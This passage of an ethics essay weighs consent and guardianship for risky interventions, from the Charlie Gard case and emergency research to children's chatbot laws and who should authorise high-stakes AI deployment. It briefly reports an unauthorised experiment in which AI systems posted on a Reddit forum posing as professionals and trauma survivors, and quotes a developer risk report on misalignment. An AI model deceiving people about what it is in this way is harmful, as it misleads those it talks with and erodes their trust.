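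The judge agreed with the hospital in April 2017. No one had ever tried the therapy on a patient, or even a mouse, with Charlie's form of the disease. The American doctor willing to provide it accepted that Charlie was very unlikely to improve. The judge said medical science might have learned something, but an experiment couldn't be in Charlie's best interests unless it offered him some prospect of benefit. That standard is stricter than the American research rules, which let parents accept a small risk to a child purely for the sake of knowledge.

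On appeal, the parents' lawyers argued for a harm threshold, under which the court should interfere only if the parents' plan risked "significant harm". English law applies the same test before a local authority can take a child into care. As *Defining the limits of parental authority* (Auckland and Goold, 2018) describes the argument, a court has to choose when parents want a treatment that no doctor will give, but here another doctor was willing. The Court of Appeal rejected the argument. When parents and a hospital disagree about a child's treatment, the court decides what is best for the child, and needn't first find that the parents were unreasonable.

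The parents then went to the European Court of Human Rights, which declared their complaint inadmissible. According to the court registry's summary of *Gard and Others v. the United Kingdom (dec.)* (2017), the choice of test was not decisive, because the English courts had found a risk of significant harm anyway. Charlie was probably in pain and the therapy wouldn't help him. In July new scans showed he had lost muscle throughout his body, and his parents accepted that nothing more could be done.

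It is less clear that the case would meet all eight of Diekema's conditions, which he wrote for cases where parents refuse treatment. Charlie's suffering was serious and immediate, and withdrawing the ventilator would end it. But many members of the public thought the parents should have had the final say, so the case may not have met the condition that most parents would support the intervention. The case also shows how far a guardian's power to refuse treatment differs from a power to demand it, since Charlie's parents could not insist on an experimental treatment even after raising the money and finding a willing doctor.

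In the High Court's *Gard (A Child), Re* (2017), the judge also said that the hospital had come to court precisely because it had no power over Charlie. He was replying to commentators who had called the child a prisoner of the National Health Service. The doctors had far more expertise than the parents, and the judge eventually agreed with them, but they couldn't act on their opinion alone. The court appointed a guardian to represent Charlie independently of his parents and the hospital. The process still wasn't entirely equal, since the parents got no legal aid and relied on lawyers who worked for free.

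### Harm or best interests

In a later article, *Parental Rights, Best Interests and Significant Harms* (2019), Auckland and Goold argue that English courts intervene too readily. They think courts should let parents choose among the available medical options unless the choice carries a serious risk of significant harm. In that case, the court would decide what was best for the child.

In *Harm is all you need?*, Birchley (2015) had earlier replied to Diekema that "harm" is as vague as "best interests". He compares four English cases in which childless couples paid clinics in Africa for fertility treatment and came home with babies who weren't genetically theirs. The couples had apparently been deceived, and all of them cared for the babies very well. One judge found the child at risk of harm from growing up with false beliefs about his birth, and removed him permanently. In two similar cases,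 according to press reports, the couples kept the child. Birchley adds that telling loving parents they are harming their child condemns them in a way that telling them something is "not in his best interests" doesn't.

The four cases show that a harm test won't make judges agree, but Diekema concedes that terms such as "serious" need interpreting. His main point is that a harm threshold gives parents the benefit of the doubt. If a judge can't tell whether the parents' choice or the doctors' is better, it leaves the decision with the parents, while a best-interests test requires the judge to pick one. Saunders (2021), in *A sufficiency threshold is not a harm principle*, would still give parents the benefit of the doubt but would drop the word "harm" and ask whether the parenting is good enough. That might not answer Birchley's worry about vagueness any better, since people also disagree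 about what good enough parenting is.

Both sides agree that doctors should not overrule a guardian on their own authority, and for anyone who wants to act on a dependant, this matters more than the disagreement. *Reconsidering Inducing Immunity?*, a 2026 article on vaccination, makes the general point that a clinician who thinks parents are harming their child may interfere only by involving a court, a child-protection agency or another public institution.

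### When there is no time to ask

Sometimes researchers can't ask anybody for consent. A man whose heart has stopped can't consent to a trial of a new resuscitation method, and his wife may be an hour away. The FDA's 1996 final rule, *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent*, created a "narrow exception" to the consent requirement for such research.

*Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*, the current text of the regulation, sets strict conditions. The patients must be in a life-threatening situation for which existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory. Getting their consent must be unfeasible, partly because nobody can tell beforehand who will need the treatment. The study must offer the patients a prospect of direct benefit, and researchers must be unable to carry it out in practice without the exception. An independent committee must monitor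 the data.

The researchers must also consult representatives of the communities where the study will take place and where its patients will come from. They have to publish the plans, risks and expected benefits before they start, and the results afterwards. During the study they must try to reach each patient's legal representative in time to ask for consent. If they can't, they should try to reach another relative and ask whether they object. Patients who recover can leave the study without penalty.

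Under this exception, the regulation requires consultation with the community, but the IRB makes the decision. A hostile public meeting might well persuade the IRB to reject a study, but the people at the meeting have no veto. Michigan State University's *HRPP Manual Section 6-9-E*, a guide for the university's researchers, therefore overstates the community's power when it says that the community in essence "consents". The consultation, the IRB's review and the requirement that the study could help the patients it enrols together replace individual consent.

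That last requirement would be hard for some AI systems to meet. Emergency department patients, like the subjects of emergency research, can't be identified in advance. But if a hospital knew that its triage software raised the risk of death for 200 patients with unusual symptoms, it couldn't claim to offer them a benefit.

### What the law asks of parents when children use chatbots

Guardianship applies most literally to AI systems that children use. Recent argument is mostly about companion chatbots, which simulate a friend, a partner or a fictional character in long-running conversations. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports on Cynthia Montoya of Colorado, whose daughter Juliana began using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. The timing alone can't show that a chatbot caused Juliana's death, but cases like hers have persuaded many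 legislators to act.

The older federal law on children's privacy requires a parent's permission only before a company collects personal data from a child under 13. That permission covers the data collection, not how a conversation might affect the child, and the law doesn't apply to teenagers.

California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, regulates chatbots' conversations with users (Nguyễn, 2025, *Gavin Newsom signs law to regulate AI, protect kids and teens*). Companies must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know that a user is a minor, they must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content and remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. None of these requirements involves parents, who needn't even know that their child is using the product.

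Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in the same session. The California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025) would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or engage in sexually explicit interactions. He promised to return to the subject, and in September 2026 he signed further laws. These include limits on chatbot sessions, according to Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

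The GUARD Act, proposed in Congress, would go further than SB 243 by banning AI companions for everyone under 18. It would also create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves. A Senate committee passed the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026 (Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). At the end of June, the full Senate had not yet voted on it.

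Other senators would give parents a larger role. A bill from Senators Kim and Husted would require parental safeguards and bar chatbots from encouraging self-harm or having romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). The House passed a package of online safety measures for children in June. A Senate committee approved different measures in August, and the two chambers still had to settle their differences, according to Hagen's *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would override state laws on AI.

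Companies have set their own rules. In 2025, OpenAI's terms required users to be at least 13 and to have a parent's permission if they were under 18. That September, the company added controls that let a parent link an account to a teenager's, set hours when the teenager can't use ChatGPT, switch off some features, and get an alert if the system detects signs of serious distress. The teenager had to agree to the link and could later break it, but the parent would then get a notification. Character.AI, a companion app, went further in November 2025 and stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

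Few of these measures work like permission for surgery. A ban takes the decision away from parents, and SB 243 doesn't give it to them. Parental controls let a parent restrict a product the child may already be using, so they resemble a right to withdraw from a study more than a right to refuse to join it. OpenAI's terms did require a parent's permission first, but that requirement protects nobody if the company doesn't check with the parent. The controls also reversed the usual order of authority, because a parent could supervise only if the child agreed. In research, the child's assent is sought in addition to the parent's permission.

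### Whether a parent's permission is enough

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, wants parents to have more say in the decision. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) argues that the bill cuts parents out and amounts to a ban on chatbots for children, which Hawley denies. A longer ITIF report, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), recommends parental controls, transparency and safeguards aimed at documented harms, and warns that broader restrictions would cut children off from useful tools.

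An age limit treats all children of the same age alike, but parents know things about their own children that a legislature doesn't. A father may know that his daughter uses a chatbot to practise Spanish, or that she has stopped seeing her friends since she started talking to one.

But parents can't see how often a product causes harm. Suppose a companion app leads one in 50,000 of the children who use it to serious self-harm each year. If a million children use it, about 20 will be harmed each year. A mother who watched her own child closely would almost certainly see nothing, and even if she compared notes with 500 other families, there would be only about a 1% chance that any of them had a case to report that year. The company, or a regulator with access to its data, could detect the pattern across all users. A parent can judge whether her child is unusually vulnerable, but she needs someone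 else to tell her what the risks are.

Parents of children in medical research have the same problem, so research rules require an independent body to review a study before parents decide. No such body has to approve a companion chatbot before a child uses it. If one applied the test for research that might benefit the child, the company would have to show that the benefits justified the risks and that the balance between them was at least as good as the alternatives offered. For a lonely teenager, those alternatives might include a school counsellor or a sports club. A tutor that discusses only maths would probably pass, but a chatbot that plays a devoted girlfriend to a 13-year-old would be less likely to.

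The reviewers would have to be independent of the companies, just as a ward's advocate must have no connection with the researchers. The way current rules are being written is not encouraging. McQue reports that Google has been helping to draft state chatbot laws while pushing for exemptions for some of its products. Early in 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, proposed a ballot measure on chatbots in California. They halted the effort after other child-safety and civil-society groups criticised the measure and the process behind it, according to an analysis by a California Assembly committee. Companies have useful knowledge of their products, but if they also decide which risks count, a parent who approves a compliant product relies on the seller's judgement.

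A ban like the one in the GUARD Act needs a different defence, because it overrules parents who would say yes. It looks too broad by Diekema's standards, because it covers a stable 17-year-old as well as a depressed 12-year-old, and less intrusive measures might prevent most of the harm. But his conditions set a high bar for forcing a proven treatment on a child whose parents object. A companion chatbot is closer to an experimental drug, and parents have never had the right to give their child any experimental drug they like. Until someone has shown that these products are reasonably safe for children, the state has good grounds for keeping the riskiest ones off the market for minors, even if some parents would allow them. The case for a ban is weaker for older teenagers, whose own agreement deserves more weight.

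Parental permission also gives the least protection to children whose parents are absent, overwhelmed or abusive, and these children may be the most likely to turn to a chatbot for company. Researchers who study neglected children can't drop the permission requirement without putting another protection in its place. For chatbots, that means safeguards that are on by default and work whether or not a parent opens the settings. Parents are even less suited to decide whether child-protection agencies should use software to help choose which families to investigate, because the parents are the people under suspicion.

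## Where the comparison with guardians fails for AI deployment

Most people affected by high-stakes AI systems are competent adults, so they have no guardian for a developer to ask. Anyone who compares deployment to surgery on a child has to explain who would take the parents' place and why a rule made for children should apply to adults.

### The argument in full

The argument by analogy runs:

1. A risky intervention on someone needs prior permission from whoever is responsible for that person's interests.
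2. The person who wants to intervene can't give that permission, however expert or well-meaning.
3. Deploying a high-stakes AI system is a risky intervention on the people it affects.
4. So developers and deployers need prior permission from whoever is responsible for the affected people's interests.

The first two premises describe medicine fairly well, except in emergencies and cases involving court orders. The third is easier to doubt, because a surgeon cuts the patient open, whereas triage software such as KATE only advises a nurse.

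Medical researchers face a similar question in cluster randomised trials, which assign whole groups, such as villages or hospital wards, to receive an intervention. Gallo, Weijer and colleagues (2012), in *What is the role and authority of gatekeepers in cluster randomized trials*, say that patients aren't research subjects if a trial affects them only indirectly, for example by getting doctors to follow established guidelines, so researchers don't need their consent. UMass Memorial could make the same argument about KATE, because its alerts go to nurses.

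But Gallo and colleagues' reason is that getting doctors to follow good evidence doesn't threaten patients' interests. That reason wouldn't apply to the invented hospital whose ranking system saves twelve of 1,800 patients and kills four of the other 200. The *Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials* (Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2012) also counts people as participants if an experiment directly manipulates their environment, and changing a patient's place in the queue comes close to that. So the third premise is plausible for a system that shifts serious risks onto people, but not for one that merely helps staff do what they should already be doing.

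The conclusion leaves open who is responsible for the affected people's interests. It could be the affected adults themselves, their community's representatives, the government, or the developer.

### Affected adults as their own guardians

On the simplest reading, each adult is responsible for her own interests. The word "guardian" then adds nothing, since permitting a risk to herself is just consenting to it. This reading rightly lets her decide, because whether a benefit is worth a risk depends on what she cares about, and she usually knows that best.

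*Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026) applies the idea to autonomous diagnostic systems in sub-Saharan Africa. When such a system analyses a patient's data and produces a clinical result, the paper counts this as a medical act, so the patient's right to know about it, refuse it or ask for a human review is an extension of ordinary consent. A clinic can respect a patient's refusal by having a doctor make the diagnosis, but a hospital with a single queue for all its patients has no similar way to respect one patient's refusal.

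Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice*, describes differences between medicine and technology besides the number of people affected. One is that people mostly agree on what medicine is for but often dispute the purpose of a new technology. For example, opponents of 3G phone masts dismissed them as "games-antennas for addicted consumers". Another is that patients have already accepted the basic premises of medicine by going to a doctor, while someone who lives near a phone mast may not have accepted those of the technology.

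The last difference is how well experts can estimate the risk. Researchers test a drug under controlled conditions and doctors prescribe it for narrow purposes, so experts can estimate its risk and leave the patient to decide whether to take it. Estimates for a new technology depend more on assumptions about how people will use it. A layperson who judges whether the risk is acceptable may therefore also be judging how large it is, which she has no special authority to do. Asveld concludes that technology calls for more extensive debate than medicine, including about whether anyone needs the product, but that an individual's judgement should be less decisive.

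Hospital AI falls between the two. Triage software has a medical purpose, but its risks depend partly on how tired nurses respond to its alerts. The case for debate seems right, because consent only lets patients accept or reject a finished proposal, and they may have a better idea. The case for giving individuals less authority when risks are uncertain is weaker. Patients can refuse an experimental drug whose risks are poorly understood, and uncertainty is usually a reason to get an independent estimate. The stronger reason to limit each person's authority is that patients share a queue, so one patient's choice can affect the others.

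### Community representatives as guardians

Researchers running cluster trials can't always ask everyone in a village or workplace for consent. They sometimes ask a "gatekeeper" instead, such as a mayor, a headteacher or a manager, and some writers call these people guardians. In a Canadian trial of a school exercise programme, teachers agreed to the programme on their pupils' behalf, whether or not the parents had let the researchers evaluate their children.

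Gallo and colleagues think gatekeepers generally have no authority to consent for other people. Unlike a guardian's dependants, the members of a cluster are mostly competent adults. They haven't authorised the gatekeeper to decide for them, and the gatekeeper may never have met them. An elected patients' council would have the same problem, although the election would give it some authority that a manager lacks.

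Representatives can properly protect interests that belong to the group. A study of breast cancer genes among Ashkenazi Jews could expose Ashkenazi Jews in general to discrimination even if every participant stayed anonymous, and the participants' consent wouldn't protect the others. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) raises a similar concern about an unauthorised experiment in which AI systems posted comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum whose rules forbid undisclosed automation. Some of the systems posed as professionals or trauma survivors. Even if everyone who replied had agreed to take part, the other members would have lost a forum where they could assume they were arguing with people.

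In such cases, Weijer and colleagues require permission from a gatekeeper with legitimate authority as well as consent from each participant. The gatekeeper can refuse the researchers access, but permission only allows them to approach individuals. An ethics committee may waive individual consent if the study would otherwise be impossible and poses no more than minimal risk.

Under those rules, no patients' council could authorise a system that added two percentage points to some patients' risk of dying. The rules may be too strict for ordinary public decisions. A town can redesign a road junction, making it safer for drivers and slightly more dangerous for cyclists, without asking each cyclist. But if the town may do this, its authority is political and doesn't resemble a guardian's.

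### Government as guardian

A fiduciary, such as a guardian, trustee or lawyer, holds power over another person's interests and must use it for that person's benefit. *Fiduciary Government*, by Criddle, Fox-Decent and colleagues, discusses the idea that public officials owe comparable duties. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, assumes something like this when he accuses governments of "a total dereliction of duty" for letting companies gamble with everyone's lives. *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) also reports his view that the heads of the main AI companies would each like to slow down but can't do so alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them.

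If Russell is right, a government can offer something a patients' council can't, because it can make every company in its territory wait at once. It also has inspectors, courts and the power to demand documents.

Still, a government is an unusual kind of guardian. *Against Fiduciary Constitutionalism* criticises American lawyers who treat their constitution as a fiduciary document, and warns that the idea is suspiciously convenient. These lawyers have used it both to justify a ruling against school segregation and to limit a doctrine about delegated power. A health minister could similarly cite a duty to protect patients as a reason either to approve triage software or to ban it.

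A worse problem is that governments often deploy these systems themselves. When a welfare agency buys software to detect fraud, the state wants to intervene and saves money if it does. If the same officials also gave permission on the claimants' behalf, they would violate the second premise of the argument. A court or an independent regulator could give permission instead, provided ministers couldn't replace the people who refused.

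### The developer as guardian

OpenAI has come close to claiming this role. Its 2018 charter says "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and promises to minimise conflicts of interest that could compromise broad benefit.

The claim has some merit. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) explains that fiduciary duties concern relationships in which one party exercises discretion over interests central to another's welfare. It argues that people who use an AI assistant over a long period come to rely on it in just the way that fiduciary law protects. A company that can change the assistant overnight does have power over them.

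Owing someone a duty doesn't give you authority to decide for them. A surgeon has strong duties to a patient but must still ask before operating. A lawyer must be loyal to a client but can't plead guilty on the client's behalf without instructions. Even if OpenAI owed humanity everything its charter says, it would still need somebody else's permission for a risky deployment. A developer that decides for competent adults which dangers are good for them is acting paternalistically, even if it chooses well.

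An AI company also has divided loyalties. According to a critique published by the LPE Project, directors of public companies such as Facebook already owe duties to shareholders, and new duties to users could conflict with those. Gioino (2026) reports that OpenAI removed all safety language from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit company, and that investors who receive a share of its profits now sit on the board. The change in wording alone doesn't prove that the company became less careful. But a parent with a financial interest in a child's operation would be a poor choice to approve it, and an AI company has a similar interest in deployment.

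OpenAI's chief executive has since described the company's role more modestly. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) writes that key decisions about AI should come from democratic processes and be "not just made by AI labs". He expects periods when the company will have to work with governments to solve serious safety problems before going further. But he doesn't name a process for making these decisions or give anyone outside the company the power to stop a release.

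### Adults who depend on other people's decisions

None of the four candidates is in quite the same position as a parent. A difference between the cases defeats the argument only if it removes the reason for asking permission. Otherwise, it may change who should be asked or how binding a refusal should be.

Doctors ask a child's parents for consent because the child can't decide, but they ask a competent adult directly. If anything, an adult's refusal carries more weight than a parent's. A court will order a blood transfusion for a child whose Jehovah's Witness parents refuse it, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the law honours a competent adult Witness's refusal. So nobody may approve a dangerous system on adults' behalf merely because those adults know less about AI than its developer does.

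A defender of the analogy could reply that developers' power makes adults dependent in one respect. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) define an ethical risk of an AI system as the possibility that someone connected with it will fail in an ethical responsibility to someone else. On their account, people are at ethical risk if they depend on someone who makes decisions about the system and whose failure in such a responsibility could wrong or harm them. A patient who has to rely on the hospital to choose safe software is therefore at ethical risk, even if the software never misjudges her.

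Douglas and colleagues use a classification from the philosopher Jonathan Wolff that separates the person who decides on a risk from those who benefit from it and those exposed to it.

| Relationship | Who decides | Who benefits | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paternalist | The developer of a self-driving taxi | Passengers | Passengers |
| Guarantor | Microsoft, which promises to pay users' legal costs if work made with certain AI tools infringes copyright | Users of the tools | Microsoft |
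| Negative externality | The developer of AI that designs surgical tools | The developer | The worker who 3D-prints the tools |
| Adjudicatory | A regulator | The people it allows to benefit from a system | Other people exposed to that system |

One system can create several of these relationships. The surgical tools are made for a particular patient's operation, so their developer has a paternalist relationship with the patient and the surgeon, who both benefit from the tools and bear their risks. The worker who prints the tools does not benefit in this way.

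Dependence turns into domination when the decision-maker has much more power and can use it arbitrarily, without effective, publicly known rules or procedures to constrain it. Passengers in a self-driving taxi depend on its developer, but Douglas and colleagues don't think the developer dominates them, because they chose the ride and the developer is accountable to them. Pedestrians and other drivers made no such choice. They can't keep the taxis off their roads except by campaigning to change the law, and only the traffic laws limit what the developer may decide, so the developer does dominate them. Patients in a waiting room are more like the pedestrians, since they came to see a doctor, not to use the software.

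The comparison with guardians holds only in part. A child needs a guardian because she can't judge a risk, but a pedestrian can judge the risk of an AI system and lacks only the power to act on her judgement. She needs some control over the developer, or rules that bind it, rather than someone to judge for her.

Douglas and colleagues ask for the second. They think people can depend on developers without being dominated by them if developers are obliged to reduce risks, must account for their decisions, and can be blamed when they fail. In the surgical case, they think this is enough and patients don't need a veto. That seems too generous unless someone outside the company enforces the obligations. They accept that a developer that neglects an obligation dominates the people who depend on it, and a patient who can only complain afterwards has had to hope that the developer would meet its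 obligations.

### Many people with opposed interests

A mother deciding about her son's operation has one child to consider, but a guardian for all 2,000 patients in the hypothetical hospital would have to choose between twelve lives in one group and four in another.

Fiduciary law already has trouble with conflicting interests. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites the observation that trustees, lawyers and company directors often owe duties to several parties who want different things. It adds that even a single user of an AI agent may have inconsistent or changing interests. Williams argues in *The Harm in the Fiduciary Myth* (2024) that leaders of large and scattered groups can't zealously pursue everyone's interests, and that personal motives often influence which members they favour. She thinks calling these leaders fiduciaries harms the members it is supposed to protect, because the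 threat of lawsuits sets leaders and members against each other when the law should encourage leaders to be trustworthy.

People also differ in how cautious they are. A mother can try to work out how much risk would suit her son, but someone acting for 2,000 strangers can't adopt one attitude to risk that suits them all.

One guardian cannot give permission for everybody when their interests conflict. The argument could survive if each group had its own representative, much as the court in the Charlie Gard case gave Charlie a guardian independent of both his parents and the hospital. But if the representative of the 200 refuses and the representative of the 1,800 agrees, guardianship offers no rule for choosing between them. Parents have no authority over a stranger's child, so the law of parental permission offers little guidance on how two families should divide a danger. The choice between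 a veto, a weighted vote and some other rule therefore has to rest on arguments about fairness and risk.

### Finding a representative

A child's parents are already her guardians when she falls ill, and the surgeon can't replace them with people more likely to consent. People affected by an AI system often have no recognised representative until someone proposes to deploy it. The deployer is then the body most likely to look for one, and it could choose someone who favours deployment.

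In cluster trials, researchers apparently relied on gatekeepers almost routinely without telling readers who these people were or why they had authority. Gallo and colleagues sampled 300 published trials and found that only 23% of the reports clearly identified a gatekeeper. But in a later survey, 95% of the 181 authors who responded said their trial had involved one.

Gallo and colleagues propose that a gatekeeper may give permission for a group if its members understand the role to include such decisions and are largely satisfied with the institutions behind it. For a breastfeeding education programme in India, researchers asked local leaders and health officials for permission. By this standard, that permission counted only if people in those communities were broadly content with how leaders were chosen and how the health system worked, and thought that leaders and officials should make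 such decisions. When this is unclear, Gallo and colleagues recommend consulting the members, partly because leaders' views are generally a poor substitute for members' own.

A trade union or an elected tribal council might pass the test for a legitimate representative, but a scattered population of benefit claimants probably has no body that would. A deployer can still consult them, but consultation in Gallo and colleagues' sense covers how to run a study, not whether to run it. A deployer that can't find a legitimate representative still has no right to decide alone, just as a surgeon has none when a child has no parents. Another independent decision-maker has to step in. This narrows the argument considerably, because for many systems someone other than the affected group will have to give permission.

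### When refusal costs other people

Parents who refuse an operation for their daughter mainly put her at risk. But if the 200 refuse the ranking system and no exemption is possible, twelve other patients whom it would have saved will die.

Medicine sometimes allows refusals that harm other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses why doctors should honour consent when doing so sets back collective health, as when nobody volunteers to test a drug that would help many. For research, the answer is that nobody has to let others use her body, but this only partly supports the 200 in refusing the ranking system. Their refusal partly protects their own lives, but it also stops the hospital from giving other patients something that doesn't belong to the 200.

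A refusal can harm third parties, so the analogy fails if it treats every refusal as final. But that harm doesn't show that the hospital can deploy the system without asking the people most affected.

### Loyalty and self-interest

A guardian owes loyalty to the dependant, while people affected by an AI system may pursue their own interests, within limits. A mother who refused surgery for her son because she hoped to inherit his money would be abusing her authority, but nobody would accuse the 200 of abuse for voting to save their own lives.

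The people affected may be justified in refusing a system out of self-interest, to defend themselves, but their self-interested approval, such as a vote by the 1,800, can't entitle anyone to endanger somebody else.

Guidelines from the UK's Medical Research Council, as Gallo and colleagues describe them, require gatekeepers who represent a group to act only in its interests and to avoid conflicts of interest, or at least disclose them. But some gatekeepers also have an organisation to run. When researchers asked Belgian headteachers to let their schools join a study of teenagers' fat intake, one declined for lack of time. That was a fair reason for the school, but it had no bearing on whether the study would have been good for the pupils. A hospital manager likewise has to think about staff and budgets, so her approval of triage software gives only the hospital's permission. Using representatives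 who owe their loyalty only to patients could fix this part of the analogy.

### No court behind the decision

When parents and doctors disagree, they can go to a judge. If patients and a hospital disagreed about triage software, usually no court would be responsible for deciding whether the hospital should deploy it.

OpenAI is a partial exception because it began as a charity. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opposes the company's restructuring, argues that the public are the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit and that the attorneys general it addresses have the power to protect them. It mentions the people of California and Delaware in particular. But enforcing a purpose as broad as benefiting all of humanity is different from deciding whether one product is too dangerous for one group of people. Most developers were also never charities.

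The lack of a tribunal is a more serious problem for AI deployment than the lack of an agreed standard. Surgeons have to ask parents for consent even though lawyers and ethicists still argue about whether courts should use a harm threshold or a best-interests test. Without a tribunal, however, either a refusal is final, no matter how much it harms other people, or the hospital is free to ignore it.

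An ethics committee might be enough for some systems, such as triage software. Nearly everyone agrees that the purpose of triage is to keep patients alive, so the committee could ask whether the software endangers any group of patients and whether a safer alternative exists. Fraud-detection software is harder to judge because people disagree about how much hardship is worth accepting to save public money. The committee could estimate how many honest claimants would lose their payments, but medical expertise wouldn't help it resolve that disagreement. This is a reason to build an institution with the authority to settle such disputes, but it doesn't weaken the case for asking permission.

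### Trying a system out first

A hospital can try software in one department, watch what happens and switch it off, but a surgeon can't test an appendectomy by doing part of it first. Altman defends this gradual approach to AI, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment. He says the company's worry about releasing the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, was misplaced in retrospect but led it to discover the strategy. He also promises to be cautious under uncertainty and to relax constraints as evidence comes in.

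Deploying a system without prior permission and removing it if it causes problems is sensible when mistakes are minor and easy to correct. In those cases, requiring permission first could do more harm than good. A hospital shouldn't need a patients' vote to try new software for booking car park spaces. But removing faulty triage software can't bring back a patient who died because of it. Removing software also gets harder over time, as staff forget the old routine or managers cut the posts it required.

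A small trial may also miss the danger. Suppose the hospital tests its ranking system on a tenth of its patients, including 20 of the 200. Each of the 20 faces an added 2% risk of dying, so the chance that the system kills none of them is 0.98²⁰, or about two in three. The managers would probably see no extra deaths and might well conclude that the system was safe for everybody.

The rules for cluster trials deal with gradual exposure by specifying when permission is needed. Researchers may assign a village or a ward to a treatment before they know who is in it. But unless an ethics committee has waived consent, Weijer and colleagues say researchers must ask each participant as soon as possible, and before any intervention or data collection affects that person. A hospital could similarly seek permission for a limited trial, then share the results and ask again before extending it. Gradual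 deployment would divide one large request into several smaller ones, and agreeing to an early request wouldn't commit anybody to a later one.

### What remains

Permission still has to come before deployment, because some losses are permanent and people lose bargaining power once a system is running. Both reasons apply to adults in a shared queue as much as to a child facing surgery. The body that should give permission will vary. A union might do it for workplace software, and an independent regulator for a system whose victims nobody can identify.

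The burden of proof also stays with whoever wants to intervene. Weijer and colleagues require researchers to justify both the treatment they are testing and what they compare it with, and say that people in the comparison group mustn't lose effective care they would otherwise have had. A hospital would likewise have to show that its ranking system was better than the current routine, and better than simple improvements such as rechecking the patients it tends to misjudge. If the hospital didn't know how the system affected people with unusual symptoms, it would have to find out, and couldn't count their inability to prove harm in its favour. But the burden must be possible to meet, because every delay harms the 1,800. Good evidence from a careful trial should be enough, even if some doubt remains.

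Finally, the intervener doesn't approve its own intervention. Weijer and colleagues accept that honest researchers are an important protection, but require independent review because researchers may have vested interests. The same reasoning applies to a developer with investors or a hospital that has already signed the contract.

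## What affected people must know before they decide

An independent reviewer can stop a developer from approving its own system, but the reviewer, like anyone else whose permission the developer needs, has to understand that system. Developers usually understand it best because they have the test results, know which weaknesses they tried to fix, and can run the model again when something looks odd. One objection to letting affected people decide is that if a hospital lets patients who know none of this decide on triage software, they will reject good tools out of fear and accept bad ones out of ignorance.

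The objection that affected people know too little to decide is partly right. It would be reckless to settle by vote how often a triage model misses sepsis. But a surgeon also knows far more than her patient, and she must still explain the operation and let the patient decide whether to have it. Developers' expertise gives them authority over the questions it can answer, but a decision about deployment includes other questions.

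### Questions of fact and questions of value

Knowing how to train a model can help someone estimate how likely it is to fail, but not decide whether that risk is worth taking, which is a question of value. In the invented hospital, an engineer can estimate that the ranking system will prevent twelve deaths among 1,800 patients and cause four among the other 200, but she has no special insight into whether preventing the twelve justifies causing the four. This is an argument for having experts estimate the outcomes and affected people judge whether they are acceptable.

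Somebody has to decide what to measure before there are any results. A developer that counts only deaths treats pain, lasting disability and an extra four hours on a hospital trolley as unimportant. Patients might have asked for those figures, so they need some say over what is tested as well as over what to do with the results.

Experts also have to decide how much evidence is enough. Suppose each of the 200 has a 3% chance of dying under the present routine and a 5% chance with the new system. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, a trial would need about 1,500 such patients in each of two groups. If the hospital split its 200 into two groups of 100, it would have roughly a one-in-ten chance of detecting the difference. Its statistician would probably report, correctly, that she had found no significant difference. The usual standard limits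 false alarms, but when there are few patients it often misses real harm. One of the 200 might reasonably accept more false alarms in order to catch more real harm, and an expert couldn't use statistics to prove her wrong.

Value judgments also affect how results are worded. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the dangers its models could pose, includes the claim "Expected harm from known misalignment is low". (A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers didn't intend.) Estimating the harm takes a great deal of expertise, but calling it low also requires a judgment about how much harm is acceptable. An outsider could accept Anthropic's estimate and still disagree that the harm is low.

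Sometimes the experts don't know either. METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models, spent much of autumn 2026 studying how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to make of it. When experts are that uncertain, people who defer to them are partly adopting the experts' attitude to risk.

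### Informed permission from a group

Informed consent requires the doctor to disclose what matters, and the patient to understand it and agree voluntarily. A patients' panel that gives permission for others should meet the same three conditions, although each works a little differently for a group.

The hospital would have to disclose the chance of harm with and without the system. It would have to give these figures separately for each group of patients the system affects differently, because an average for all 2,000 patients would hide the added risk to the 200. It would also have to disclose the alternatives it rejected, what it doesn't know, and who makes money from the purchase.

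People don't need to know engineering to decide whether a system should be used, just as they can consent to a general anaesthetic without knowing how it acts on the brain. They need to know what could happen to them and how likely it is, and "of 200 patients like you, about four more would die" is probably easier to grasp than "two percentage points". The hospital could check that panel members understand the risk by asking them to explain it in their own words. A panel has an advantage over a patient about to have surgery, because its members can study a proposal for weeks and call in people who disagree about it. But the permission then depends on what perhaps twenty people understood, so the panel should have to explain its decision to the other patients.

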